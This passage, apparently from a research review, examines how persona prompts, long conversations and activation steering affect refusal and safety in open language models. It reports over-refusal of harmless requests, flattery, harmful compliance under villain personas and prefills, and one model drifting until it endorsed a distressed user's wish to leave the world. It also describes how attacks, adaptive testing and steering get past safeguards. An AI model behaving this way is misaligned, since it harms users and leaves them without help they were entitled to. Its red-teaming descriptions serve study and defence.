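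Refusals can depend heavily on language, even without a persona. In *SomaliBench Eval* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B both refused all 100 test prompts in English, but in Somali Llama refused only 7% and Gemma 60%. These gaps fit better with refusals learned mainly from English examples than with values that are the same in every language.

A model that rarely refuses harmful requests in a language such as Somali may still give little harmful help, because it may handle the language too poorly to give a useful answer. Scoring also needs care when the model handles the language well enough. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) found that in languages including Malay and Telugu, models sometimes gave a warning followed by partial harmful instructions.

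Some models instead refuse too often. *IndicSafe* (2026), a benchmark for South Asian languages, found that one version of Mistral-7B refused 61.6% of harmless prompts in Punjabi. That model would probably appear to resist villain personas in Punjabi, and a tester would need to try harmless personas, such as a grocer or schoolteacher, to find out that its refusals are not specific to villains.

Safety training can reduce differences between languages, even for languages it doesn't cover. In *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), researchers gave models extra safety training in many languages but left out others, including Basque. The share of harmless Basque requests that Llama refused still fell from 22.0% to 4.9%. The no-persona comparison also has to be in the same language as the villain persona, because *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) reports that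 the default assistant varies between languages.

### Testing models after persona unlearning

Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Persona Unlearning*, tested the same models under several of these changes. They tried to make the models unable to adopt five personas: one that flatters the user, one that invents facts, a rude one, an indifferent one and an evil one. The aim was for a model to still know what a rude person is like but no longer act like one when told to.

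Their method, PACE, changes the model's weights. The researchers collect pairs of answers to the same question, one in an unwanted persona, such as a rude assistant, and one in a desirable counterpart, such as a courteous assistant. They use these pairs to find a direction in the model's internal activations that separates the two personas. They then train the model so that a prompt asking for rudeness no longer shifts its activations in the rude direction, while keeping the rest of its activations close to those the courteous prompt produces.

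The tests use 50 new questions for each persona, combined with five newly worded persona instructions. A language model judges how strongly each answer expresses the persona, from 0 (not at all) to 4 (dominant). If $\bar L$ is the average judgement, the Target Forgetting score is

$$\mathrm{TF}=25\,(4-\bar L)$$

A score of 100 means that the judge saw no trace of the persona, and 0 means that it dominated every answer.

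| Persona | Llama-3.1-8B, original | Llama-3.1-8B, after PACE | Qwen3.8-27B, original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic | 3.6 | 100.0 | 3.8 |
| Hallucinating | 13.1 | 93.6 | 36.6 |
| Impolite | 3.7 | 100.0 | 4.5 |
| Apathetic | 41.2 | 100.0 | 35.8 |
| Evil | 64.1 | 100.0 | 93.7 |

Without unlearning (last column), Qwen3.8-27B almost never took on the evil persona, but it flattered and insulted users on request. Neither poor understanding of the prompt nor strong default behavior can explain why it resisted one instruction and followed the others.

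Li and colleagues then had a second language model try to bring the persona back in the edited Llama, with five successive attempts per question. For each attempt, the second model wrote new text to surround the question. It could see the earlier replies but not the scores. The researchers based TF on the worst of the five answers. In another test, they continued the conversation with four follow-up questions written in advance.

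| Persona | TF, worst of five attempts | TF, range over five turns |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic | 75.5 | 94.5–99.5 |
| Hallucinating | 70.5 | 86.5–92.0 |
| Impolite | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Apathetic | 99.0 | 98.0–100.0 |
| Evil | 91.5 | 98.0–100.0 |

On the same questions without the extra text, the sycophantic persona had scored 99.5 and the hallucinating one 90.5. Part of each drop comes from taking the worst of five answers. If every attempt failed independently at the original rate, the sycophancy score would fall by at most about 2 points, so the second model's prompts must have caused most of its drop. For hallucination, the same calculation allows a fall to about 61, which is lower than the 70.5 that Li and colleagues observed, so repetition alone could account for that drop.

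The averages also don't show how severe the failures were. A score of 75.5 could mean that the model eventually showed a trace of flattery on nearly every question, or that it adopted the full persona on about a quarter of them. A user probably wouldn't notice a trace of flattery, but the full persona could have serious consequences for someone asking whether to take out a risky mortgage.

The conversation test was milder, because its follow-up questions didn't push the model towards the persona. The language test covered only rudeness. Li and colleagues translated the prompts into Chinese, French, Spanish and German, and TF was 100 in all four as well as in English. Sycophancy would have been a harder test, because rudeness was the trait the edited model resisted best over five attempts.

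A rival unlearning method had a TF score for rudeness of 37.0 in English and 91.0 in Chinese. The difference could mean that the method worked better in Chinese or that the model was worse at being rude in Chinese. We can't tell which, because the test measured only TF.

A model can also get a high TF because it no longer writes coherent answers. In an early trial, one of the older methods scored 75.0 for rudeness, but only 3 of its 250 answers were coherent enough to judge. Li and colleagues therefore also scored the quality of the answers and how well the model could still play the desirable counterpart. The edited Llama did well on both for most personas.

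The counterparts are a weak control, however, because a courteous, honest and caring character is very close to the default assistant. A model that had stopped responding to personas could still pass this test. After rudeness was removed, Llama's accuracy on an instruction-following benchmark fell by 10.5 points, so it may have become somewhat less responsive to instructions in general. Testing it with a harmless persona unlike the default assistant, such as a pirate, would have helped to settle this.

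### Longer conversations

Five turns are few compared with a real role-play session. *Persistent Personas?* tested seven models in dialogues of more than 100 rounds, using eight fictional characters, including a vampire and the manager from *The Office*. Some dialogues were interviews about the character's life and opinions, and others were requests for ordinary help, such as a shortbread recipe. The researchers stopped each dialogue at ten points and asked the same test questions each time, including requests that a model should refuse and harmless ones that only sound dangerous.

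The personas faded in both kinds of dialogue, and faster when the user wanted ordinary help. By the end, answers with and without a persona had 41% fewer recognisable differences in wording. The dialogues fitted easily within the models' memory limits, so the models still had the persona description. The researchers suggest that the growing conversation dilutes the description's effect.

At the start, the personas made models more willing to answer harmful requests and more likely to refuse harmless ones. The models then refused harmful requests more often, approaching the rate of a model with no persona. Gemma 3 27B, playing the vampire, at first described how to hurt someone but refused after 102 rounds. By then it was hardly playing the vampire, so a tester who looked only at that round might wrongly call it resistant to the persona.

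Refusals of harmless requests also rose, but only in the interviews. Gemini 2.5 Flash, playing the teenage heroine of *Juno*, refused to give Minnie Mouse's home address, while the same model with no persona explained where she lives. A simple return to the default assistant's behavior doesn't explain this rise, because the characters already refused more harmless requests than the default did. An overall refusal rate would combine refusals of harmful and harmless requests and make the model look safer than it is.

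Harmless but unfriendly personas can help to show whether a model drops a persona because of safety training or because it tends to return to its default behaviour. *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (Reani, Zhang and Tian, 2026) used a sarcastic persona and a cold one in 100-turn dialogues, and tested a harmful persona separately. Playing a cold but competent adviser involves nothing that a model should refuse, so if the coldness fades, safety training against harmful requests is an unlikely reason.

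A model's default assistant manner can also change over a long session. *ContextEcho* (2026) reports that many of the 23 models it tested drifted from that manner in long coding sessions, some almost immediately and others after tens of steps. A single reminder largely restored the manner. The no-persona comparison therefore has to be as long as the persona conversation.

The content of a conversation seems to matter more than its length. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) had a second copy of each model play a user who kept pursuing a harmful request. Their three open models gave safe replies 85% to 100% of the time at first. This fell to between 38% and 61% by the sixth reply, and to between 15% and 44% by the fifty-first.

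That study gave its models no persona, tested only two harmful requests and relied on one automated safety classifier. But the contrast with the shortbread conversations fits the mixture account of characters, in which recipes are evidence for a helpful assistant and earlier concessions for a compliant one. The replies kept getting less safe even as the classifier rated more of the user's messages as safe, which suggests that earlier exchanges influenced the replies as well as the latest message.

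### What a clean result rules out

A model that never fails in a test may still fail in use. If it fails with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, the chance of $n$ clean attempts in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The usual upper limit on the failure rate is the value of $p$ that makes this chance 5%:

| Attempts with no failures | Highest failure rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
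| 90 | 3.3% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Zero failures in 60 attempts is compatible with a true failure rate of up to nearly 5%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had no failures in 90 requests for health disinformation, which is compatible with a rate of up to about 3%. For large samples, dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives almost the same upper limit.

Small failure rates also add up over repeated attempts. A model that fails 1% of the time has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 100 independent attempts, because $1-0.99^{100}\approx 0.63$. One user could make that many attempts in an afternoon by pressing "regenerate".

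These figures assume that the attempts are independent, but rewordings of the same villain usually aren't. Suppose a test uses ten villains with six wordings each, for 60 prompts. If a model that resists one wording of a villain nearly always resists the other five, the test amounts to about ten independent attempts. Even if the model resisted all 60 prompts, it would still be plausible that 26% of villains would succeed. Adding fifty new characters would be far more informative than adding fifty new wordings.

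Adaptive testers deliberately break the assumption by using each refusal to choose the next attempt. Guo and colleagues' attacking model kept improving against a finished model with this method, and a tester with the right access could also try a prefill. More generally, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive testing to overcome 12 published defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time, although most were originally reported to have failure rates near zero.

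A fixed set of prompts is better for comparing two models or tracking one model over time, because the test stays the same. However, its failure rate is a poor guide to what a determined user could do. An adaptive test gives a better idea of the worst case, but the result depends on how much effort the tester puts in. Finding no failures after a week of work by specialists is much stronger evidence than finding none after five attempts per question, so a claim of resistance should include the number of attempts and what the tester could see and change.

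## What personas do inside the model

When a model told to play a villain refuses a request, it may never have taken on the character, or it may have taken on the character and kept its own values. The refusal looks much the same in both cases, but researchers with access to the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) can look for the difference in the calculations behind it. Their results suggest that taking on a character and refusing harmful requests are partly separate processes. It is less clear what this means for users who can only write prompts.

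### Activations, directions and steering

A language model processes text in a stack of layers. At each layer it represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations, and each layer adds its results to a running total called the residual stream. We can think of each list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A direction in that space is a pattern of changes in the numbers, and some directions correspond to traits such as rudeness.

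To find one, a researcher records the activations while the model gives rude answers and again while it gives polite ones, averages each set, and subtracts:

$$v=\bar h_{\text{rude}}-\bar h_{\text{polite}}$$

Suppose each list had only two numbers, and the averages were (5, 1) for rude answers and (2, 5) for polite ones. Then $v$ is (3, −4), and adding it to the polite average gives the rude average. Adding a vector like $v$ to a model's activations is called activation steering, and researchers add a larger or smaller multiple of $v$ to make the effect stronger or weaker.

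The projection of an activation onto $v$ measures how far the activation lies in that direction. In this example, it is 2.2 for the average rude answer and −2.8 for the average polite one. Researchers compare two directions using the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if the directions point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

Reading a projection doesn't change the model's activations, so it shows what happened under a real prompt. Steering can show that a direction affects behaviour, but it may put the model into a state that no prompt would produce.

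### The Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues applied these methods to whole characters in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Their 275 roles ranged from consultants to ghosts and hives, and each model gave 1,200 answers per role. The researchers discarded answers in which the model didn't play the role, then averaged the activations over the rest to get a vector for each character. They also recorded the default assistant answering the same questions.

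They then looked for the directions along which the characters differed most. In all three models, the main direction ran from fantastical or theatrical figures, such as bards and ghosts, to roles such as evaluator and analyst. The default assistant was within 3% of the range's length from the evaluator and analyst end. On the next nine directions, it was much nearer the middle.

The Assistant Axis is a simpler version of the same direction:

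$$v=\bar h_{\text{assistant}}-\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r\in R}\bar h_r$$

Here $\bar h_{\text{assistant}}$ is the default assistant's average activation, and $R$ is the set of roles the model fully took on, each with average activation $\bar h_r$. A high projection onto $v$ means the model is behaving much like its default assistant.

To test whether the axis affects behaviour, Lu and colleagues gave models 50 roles near the assistant end, such as debugger, which models usually take on only partially. They then asked questions such as "Who are you?" while steering the models away from the assistant. Qwen, Llama and Gemma all became more likely to adopt another identity. When given the role of economist, Qwen normally replied that Alibaba had developed it, but when steered, it said it was born in São Paulo. Llama took on new identities most readily, and Gemma mostly invented nonhuman ones. Stronger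 steering made Llama's and Gemma's replies mystical and theatrical, so pushing a model further from the assistant doesn't keep improving its role-play.

Some models may appear immune to persona instructions because their default character outweighs the persona, and this experiment supports that explanation. Qwen had evidently processed the instruction to be an economist, since steering it in one direction was enough to make it play the role more fully.

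The researchers also tested harmful personas, using 1,100 combinations of a system prompt and a question from an existing dataset. The models gave harmful answers in 65.3% to 88.5% of cases, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when given the questions alone. The dataset's personas were meant to comply with harmful requests, so these rates are a poor estimate of how often a model playing an ordinary villain from a novel would give harmful answers.

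Steering towards the assistant significantly reduced harmful answers, mostly without producing refusals. For example, when Llama was playing an eco-extremist and had to suggest ways to disrupt a business, it proposed a boycott instead of the vandalism it had proposed without steering. Counting only refusals would have missed most of the improvement.

The axis measures distance from the assistant rather than harm. In another experiment, Qwen answered an innocent question in one of the 275 roles and then received a harmful question. The further the first answer was from the assistant end, the more often the second was harmful, but the correlation was only moderate, at 0.39 to 0.52. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant, and the demon gave more harmful answers. Answers at the assistant end were very rarely followed by harmful ones, so staying there seems to protect a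 model. Once a model moves away, its safety depends on which character it takes on.

### Activation capping

Constant steering towards the assistant would affect every answer, including good ones. Lu and colleagues therefore devised activation capping, which intervenes only when the projection falls below a chosen threshold $\tau$:

$$h\leftarrow h-v\cdot\min(\langle h,v\rangle-\tau,\,0)$$

In this formula, $h$ is the activation, $v$ is the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1, and $\langle h,v\rangle$ is the projection. For example, let $v$ be (0.6, 0.8) and $\tau$ be 2.

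| Activation before | Projection before | Change | Activation after | Projection after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 5) | 7 | None | (5, 5) | 7 |
| (5, −5) | −1 | Adds 3 × (0.6, 0.8) | (6.8, −2.6) | 2 |

The second activation moves just far enough to reach the threshold. Its components at right angles to the axis, which might represent the topic or the grammar, stay the same.

The researchers tried many thresholds and ranges of layers. The best setting capped 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, and it reduced harmful answers to the persona prompts by nearly 60%. The models did about as well as before on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. The researchers report no capping results for Gemma.

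A 60% reduction still leaves many harmful answers when the starting rate is this high. A model that had given harmful answers 80% of the time would still give them 32% of the time. The 60% figure may also slightly overstate the reduction, because the researchers chose the best setting using the same prompts and tests they used to report the results.

None of the four capability tests measures role-play, and capping could easily damage it. The threshold was close to the default assistant's average projection, so a character as unlike the assistant as a pirate would be well below it. In one example, a capped Qwen still accepted the role of an information broker who deals in inside tips, but it refused the unethical requests or suggested legal alternatives, as a model would if it played the role and kept its own values. One conversation isn't enough to tell how often this happens, or whether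 a capped model can still sound like a pirate.

### How loosely training ties a model to the assistant

Lu and colleagues present two main kinds of evidence, one stronger than the other, that training ties a model only loosely to its default character.

Persona prompts easily moved the models away from the assistant persona, which is what a user who asks for a pirate wants and what fiction requires. The high rate of harmful answers is more worrying, because it shows that the models' safety didn't carry over to the new personas.

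Second, the models also drifted when nobody had assigned a persona. The researchers ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four kinds of topic, with other language models playing the users. Coding and writing help kept the models near the assistant character. Therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI moved them well away from it, whichever model played the user. In one case study, Llama drifted over a long conversation with a simulated user in distress until it endorsed the user's wish to leave the world behind. Drift of this kind is better evidence that the models are weakly tied to the assistant character, because nobody had asked them to play a different one.

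Models may be only loosely tied to the assistant persona, but they can also return to it after drifting away. The content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next answer fell on the axis, so an ordinary question could bring a model back. When an uncapped Qwen played the information broker, it at first answered every unethical question. After it had given several practical explanations, its projection returned to the assistant's range, and it then refused half the time when asked how to get a fake passport.

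Lu and colleagues' three models don't use extended reasoning, and none was at the frontier. *ContextEcho* tested newer models and found that neither a model's family nor its level of reasoning was enough to predict how far it drifted. Summarising the conversation to save space didn't reliably undo the drift. In a closer look at when drift began, one model hardly drifted. Drift therefore also occurs in models other than Lu and colleagues' three, but how easily a model drifts probably has to be measured for each one.

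A model may also keep part of its assistant persona while playing someone else. *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) looked for this in Gemma-3-4B with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into thousands of simpler features, many of which people can interpret. The model answered emotional messages as the default assistant, a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog, and it wrote stories about other characters.

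They found that the role-play personas kept a core of features linked to the assistant, while the characters in stories lacked it. The main findings also held in Llama-3.1-8B. This suggests that answering as a character and writing about one are different tasks for a model, even when the character is the same. It also gives some support to the idea that an actor remains present behind the part. But only five of the features at the middle layer and two at the late one specifically brought out the assistant, and some of those produced habits such as repeatedly offering help. A persona with these habits has kept the assistant's manners but may not have kept its values.

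### Safe when prompted, unsafe when steered

A persona's effect on safety may depend on how a researcher gives it to the model, as well as on the persona's character. In *Persona Non Grata*, Li and colleagues compared three ways of giving a model the same personalities: system prompts, five harmless sample dialogues added to the prompt, and steering. The table gives the average share of answers that a classifier marked unsafe.

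| Model | System prompt | Prompt and harmless examples | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.3% | 5.9% | 61.8% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 31.6% | 2.8% | 10.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 25.2% | 22.5% | 9.4% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 28.9% | 23.0% | 3.5% |

Llama looks like the safest of the four models under a system prompt but is by far the least safe under steering. In the middle column, harmless examples of the character almost eliminated Gemma's unsafe answers but barely helped the Qwen models. The examples may have demonstrated that even a nasty character can behave acceptably, or may just have prompted safer answers. Llama's unsafe rate was 2.8% with examples but no persona, compared with 3.3% with no examples at all, so examples alone seem to help a little.

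When Llama was prompted to adopt a conscientious and agreeable persona, 3.8% of its answers were unsafe, among the lowest rates for any persona. When it was steered toward the same persona, 81.8% were unsafe, the highest rate, above that of a persona combining narcissism, manipulativeness and psychopathy. The same reversal occurred in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a reasoning model.

Li and colleagues offer a partial explanation. Of all the trait directions in Llama, the one for conscientiousness points furthest away from the direction associated with refusing, so adding conscientiousness also subtracts some of the refusal direction. The model may have learned the conscientiousness direction from examples in which conscientious people finish the tasks they are given, although a person would expect a conscientious character to follow safety rules.

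The reversal remained when Li and colleagues adjusted the steering until the persona was about as noticeable in harmless answers as it was with prompting, so it wasn't simply a result of steering being stronger. It didn't occur for every persona, since another was safer when steered (29.5% unsafe) than when prompted (41.4%). Weaker steering still reversed the order of the personas (correlation −0.90, p = 0.037), but these figures imply that the comparison involved only about five personas.

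The comparison between models is harder to trust. Li and colleagues steered every model with a push of the same fixed size, whereas Lu and colleagues scaled theirs to the typical size of each model's activations. The same push might be large relative to Llama's activations but small relative to Gemma's. This could explain why Gemma's unsafe rate under steering varied only from 9.5% to 11.7% across personas. Li and colleagues take this narrow range as a sign that Gemma is robust to steering, but a push too weak to have much effect would also produce a narrow range.

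The order of the personas under system prompts was similar in all four models, with correlations from 0.71 to 0.96, so a developer could reasonably use one model to guess which prompted personas will cause trouble in another. But in Llama, that ranking would be misleading for personas created by steering.

### Separating the persona from the refusal

A persona might lead to a harmful answer by weakening refusal, by supplying a character who wants to help, or both. Bosco and Srinivasan (September 2026) tried to separate these possibilities in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*. Most of their experiments used Falcon-Mamba-7B. Most language models carry information through the text with a mechanism called attention, but this model uses a continually updated memory.

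They estimated a refusal direction by subtracting the model's average activations on harmless prompts from those on harmful ones. They estimated a persona direction from how activations changed when a role-play prompt surrounded a harmful request. The cosine similarity between the two directions was −0.30, so the persona pushed activations slightly against the refusal direction but mostly perpendicular to it.

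The researchers could then strengthen refusal, suppress the persona, or do both. They also tried this on Mistral-7B, a conventional model, with a stronger persona prompt. Each harmful request was placed inside a role-play prompt, and the percentages below show how often a safety classifier marked the model's answer unsafe.

| Intervention | Falcon-Mamba-7B | Mistral-7B, stronger persona prompt |
|---|---|---|
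| None | 81.5% | 97.0% |
| Strengthen refusal | 38.0% | 77.0% |
| Suppress the persona | 79.5% | 96.0% |
| Both | 17.5% | 5.0% |

These figures measure harmful compliance under one kind of attack per model. They don't measure how fully either model played its character.

Suppressing the persona did almost nothing by itself but made a large difference when refusal was also strengthened. If each intervention had removed the same proportion of unsafe answers in combination as it did alone, using both would have left 37% for Falcon-Mamba and 76% for Mistral. The actual figures were much lower, which suggests that the two interventions work on different parts of the problem.

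In a related test that strengthened only refusal, 169 of Falcon-Mamba's 200 answers began with a disclaimer, up from 13. But 30% of the answers were still unsafe. Some moved straight from the disclaimer into instructions, so a tester who read only the first sentence would have thought that the model had resisted. Bosco and Srinivasan think that the model returns to character as it writes because the persona is still in the prompt.

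How much the persona and refusal directions overlap depends on where in the model they are measured. In Mistral, they were nearly at right angles in the attention output (cosine −0.02) but closely aligned in the residual stream (0.76). When the persona was removed and refusal was added in the residual stream, the attack still succeeded every time, because removing the persona also cancelled the added refusal.

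This result may not generalise far. Bosco and Srinivasan say that the two-direction method doesn't carry over to other attacks. Their persona direction comes from particular role-play prompts, so it may capture the style of those prompts more than personas in general. The low figure for Mistral comes from a single run.

Refusal may also depend on more than one direction. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) describes earlier findings on this point as conflicting. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports that removing one direction disabled refusal in an OLMo model but not in OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS. Strengthening one refusal direction might therefore leave other parts of refusal unchanged.

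### What later training leaves in place

Safety training could make a model ignore instructions to play a villain by removing its ability to represent villains, or by making that ability harder to use. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* bears on this question because it looked for directions for four traits (evil, sycophancy, rudeness and humour) at 17 points during the pretraining of OLMo-3-7B.

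A pretrained model doesn't reliably follow instructions, so researchers gave it descriptions of a character called Alex and let it continue the text. Usable directions appeared after only 0.22% of pretraining, and may have existed earlier, when the model was still too incoherent to test. The early directions roughly resembled the final ones, with a cosine of about 0.3, but they still brought out the traits when the researchers added them to the finished, instruction-tuned model.

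OLMo's later training had three stages. The first, supervised fine-tuning, reduced only the effect of steering with the rudeness direction. The second, preference training, reduced the effects of the evil and sycophancy directions. Jun and colleagues found that a related OLMo model became much worse at playing immoral characters during the same stage. The third, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, had little further effect.

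This is roughly what we would expect in the mixture-of-characters picture if later training made a villain less likely without removing him. But the evidence is weaker for the evil persona, which matters most here. When the researchers repeated the work on Apertus-8B, evil directions taken from the model before it reached 13 trillion tokens of pretraining had almost no effect on the finished model, while those for rudeness and sycophancy mostly still worked. Later training may therefore leave more of the villain in some models than in others. An added direction could also produce cruel text in a model that would never use that direction under an ordinary prompt.

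The idea that something harmful can remain inside a model that gives a safe answer is older than these studies. *Who's asking?* (Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) tested Llama 2 13B chat, which has 40 layers, on requests for harmful content that another model had reworded to sound less obviously harmful. The model answered, or seemed willing to answer, 39% of them. That rose to 56% when the researchers skipped some of the later layers in producing the first token of the reply, using the activations from layer 13 onwards.

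They concluded that safety training adds safeguards at particular layers without removing the harmful material underneath. That is plausible, but their method skipped layers only for the first token. If this kept the model from opening with "Sorry", the complete model then continued from a different opening, much as it does after a prefill. The result may partly reflect how much a refusal depends on its first word.

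Most of the study tested personas attributed to the user rather than roles the model is told to play, such as a villain. Steering the model away from a selfish user persona raised the response rate to 52%. Writing kind statements about the user in the prompt was much less effective, and of the kindly personas tested, only curiosity significantly raised the rate. The researchers suspected that the model distrusted users who vouched for their own good character.

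### States that no prompt can reach

The main objection to this kind of evidence is that a model can be easy to steer into harmful behaviour and still resist every prompt a user could write. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) supports this objection with a proof.

The basic idea is simple. A model accepts prompts up to some maximum length, made from a fixed set of tokens, so the number of possible prompts is enormous but finite. Each one produces a particular set of activations. The reachable activations are therefore scattered points in a continuous space, and adding a steering vector to one of them will almost certainly land between the points. If $\tilde r$ is a steered activation and $r'$ is an unsteered activation from any prompt, then under the proof's assumptions

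$$P(\tilde r=r')=0$$

The proof covers directions calculated by subtracting averages, like most in this section. Even if someone chose a vector to force a match at one token, the activations would almost certainly differ at the next.

Mishra and colleagues checked this on three small models with an algorithm that works out a prompt from its activations. It recovered ordinary prompts but failed at the first token on steered activations. They also showed Llama-3.2-1B up to 64 examples of harmful requests being answered. With 32 or more examples, the model often stopped refusing, as it did under steering, but its activations had moved further from the steered ones.

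The proof is only about exact matches, so it is less damaging than it may seem. Adding even a tiny vector would usually produce an activation that no prompt can reproduce exactly, although the model's answers would stay the same. For safety, we need to know whether some prompt comes close enough to have the same effect, which Mishra and colleagues leave to future work. Different internal states can also lead to equally harmful answers. In the test with 64 examples, for example, prompting and steering both overcame refusal, seemingly in different ways.

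Their most relevant evidence is a version of Llama-3-8B that other researchers had trained to withstand disturbances to its activations. They compared it with the ordinary version on 572 harmful requests, using a short prefill and then steering:

| Model | No attack | Short prefill | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 3.8% | 92.8% | 99.0% |
| Specially trained version | 0.0% | 0.0% | 91.0% |

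The special training stopped the prefill attack completely but hardly affected steering. So a model that can be steered may still resist a given attack on the prompt. However, the prefill was only one very simple attack, and a tester who adapted to each refusal might have found a prompt that worked.

The objection applies mainly to the claims that depend on steering. When Lu and colleagues measured where a role prompt had moved Qwen, or how far Llama had drifted during a conversation, they used activations produced by real text. The harmful answers to their persona prompts were also produced without steering. Llama's 81.8% unsafe rate as a steered, conscientious persona shows how the model's internal directions are arranged, and it would matter to anyone who used steering to build a product. Someone who could only prompt the same model would have seen the 3.8% rate.

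When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can steer the model by changing its activations, so a weakness to steering is also a weakness in actual use. Users generally can't steer a model whose weights are private, so the prompt results are more relevant for those models.

All the internal measurements in this section come from open-weight models with half a billion to 70 billion parameters. Lu and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, studied other companies' open models. None of this evidence shows whether Claude resists playing villains because training ties it more tightly to its default character, because it recognises the prompts, or because it keeps its values in every role.

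The developer of a private model could learn more by repeating the measurements, without steering the model. It could prompt the model to play a pirate and then a callous landlord, and measure how far each persona moved the model's internal state from the default assistant. If both moved it equally far and the landlord's answers stayed harmless, the model would probably be playing the role while keeping its values. If only the pirate moved it, the model would more likely be ignoring the landlord persona. If neither did, a strong default character or a poor understanding of personas would be the better explanation.
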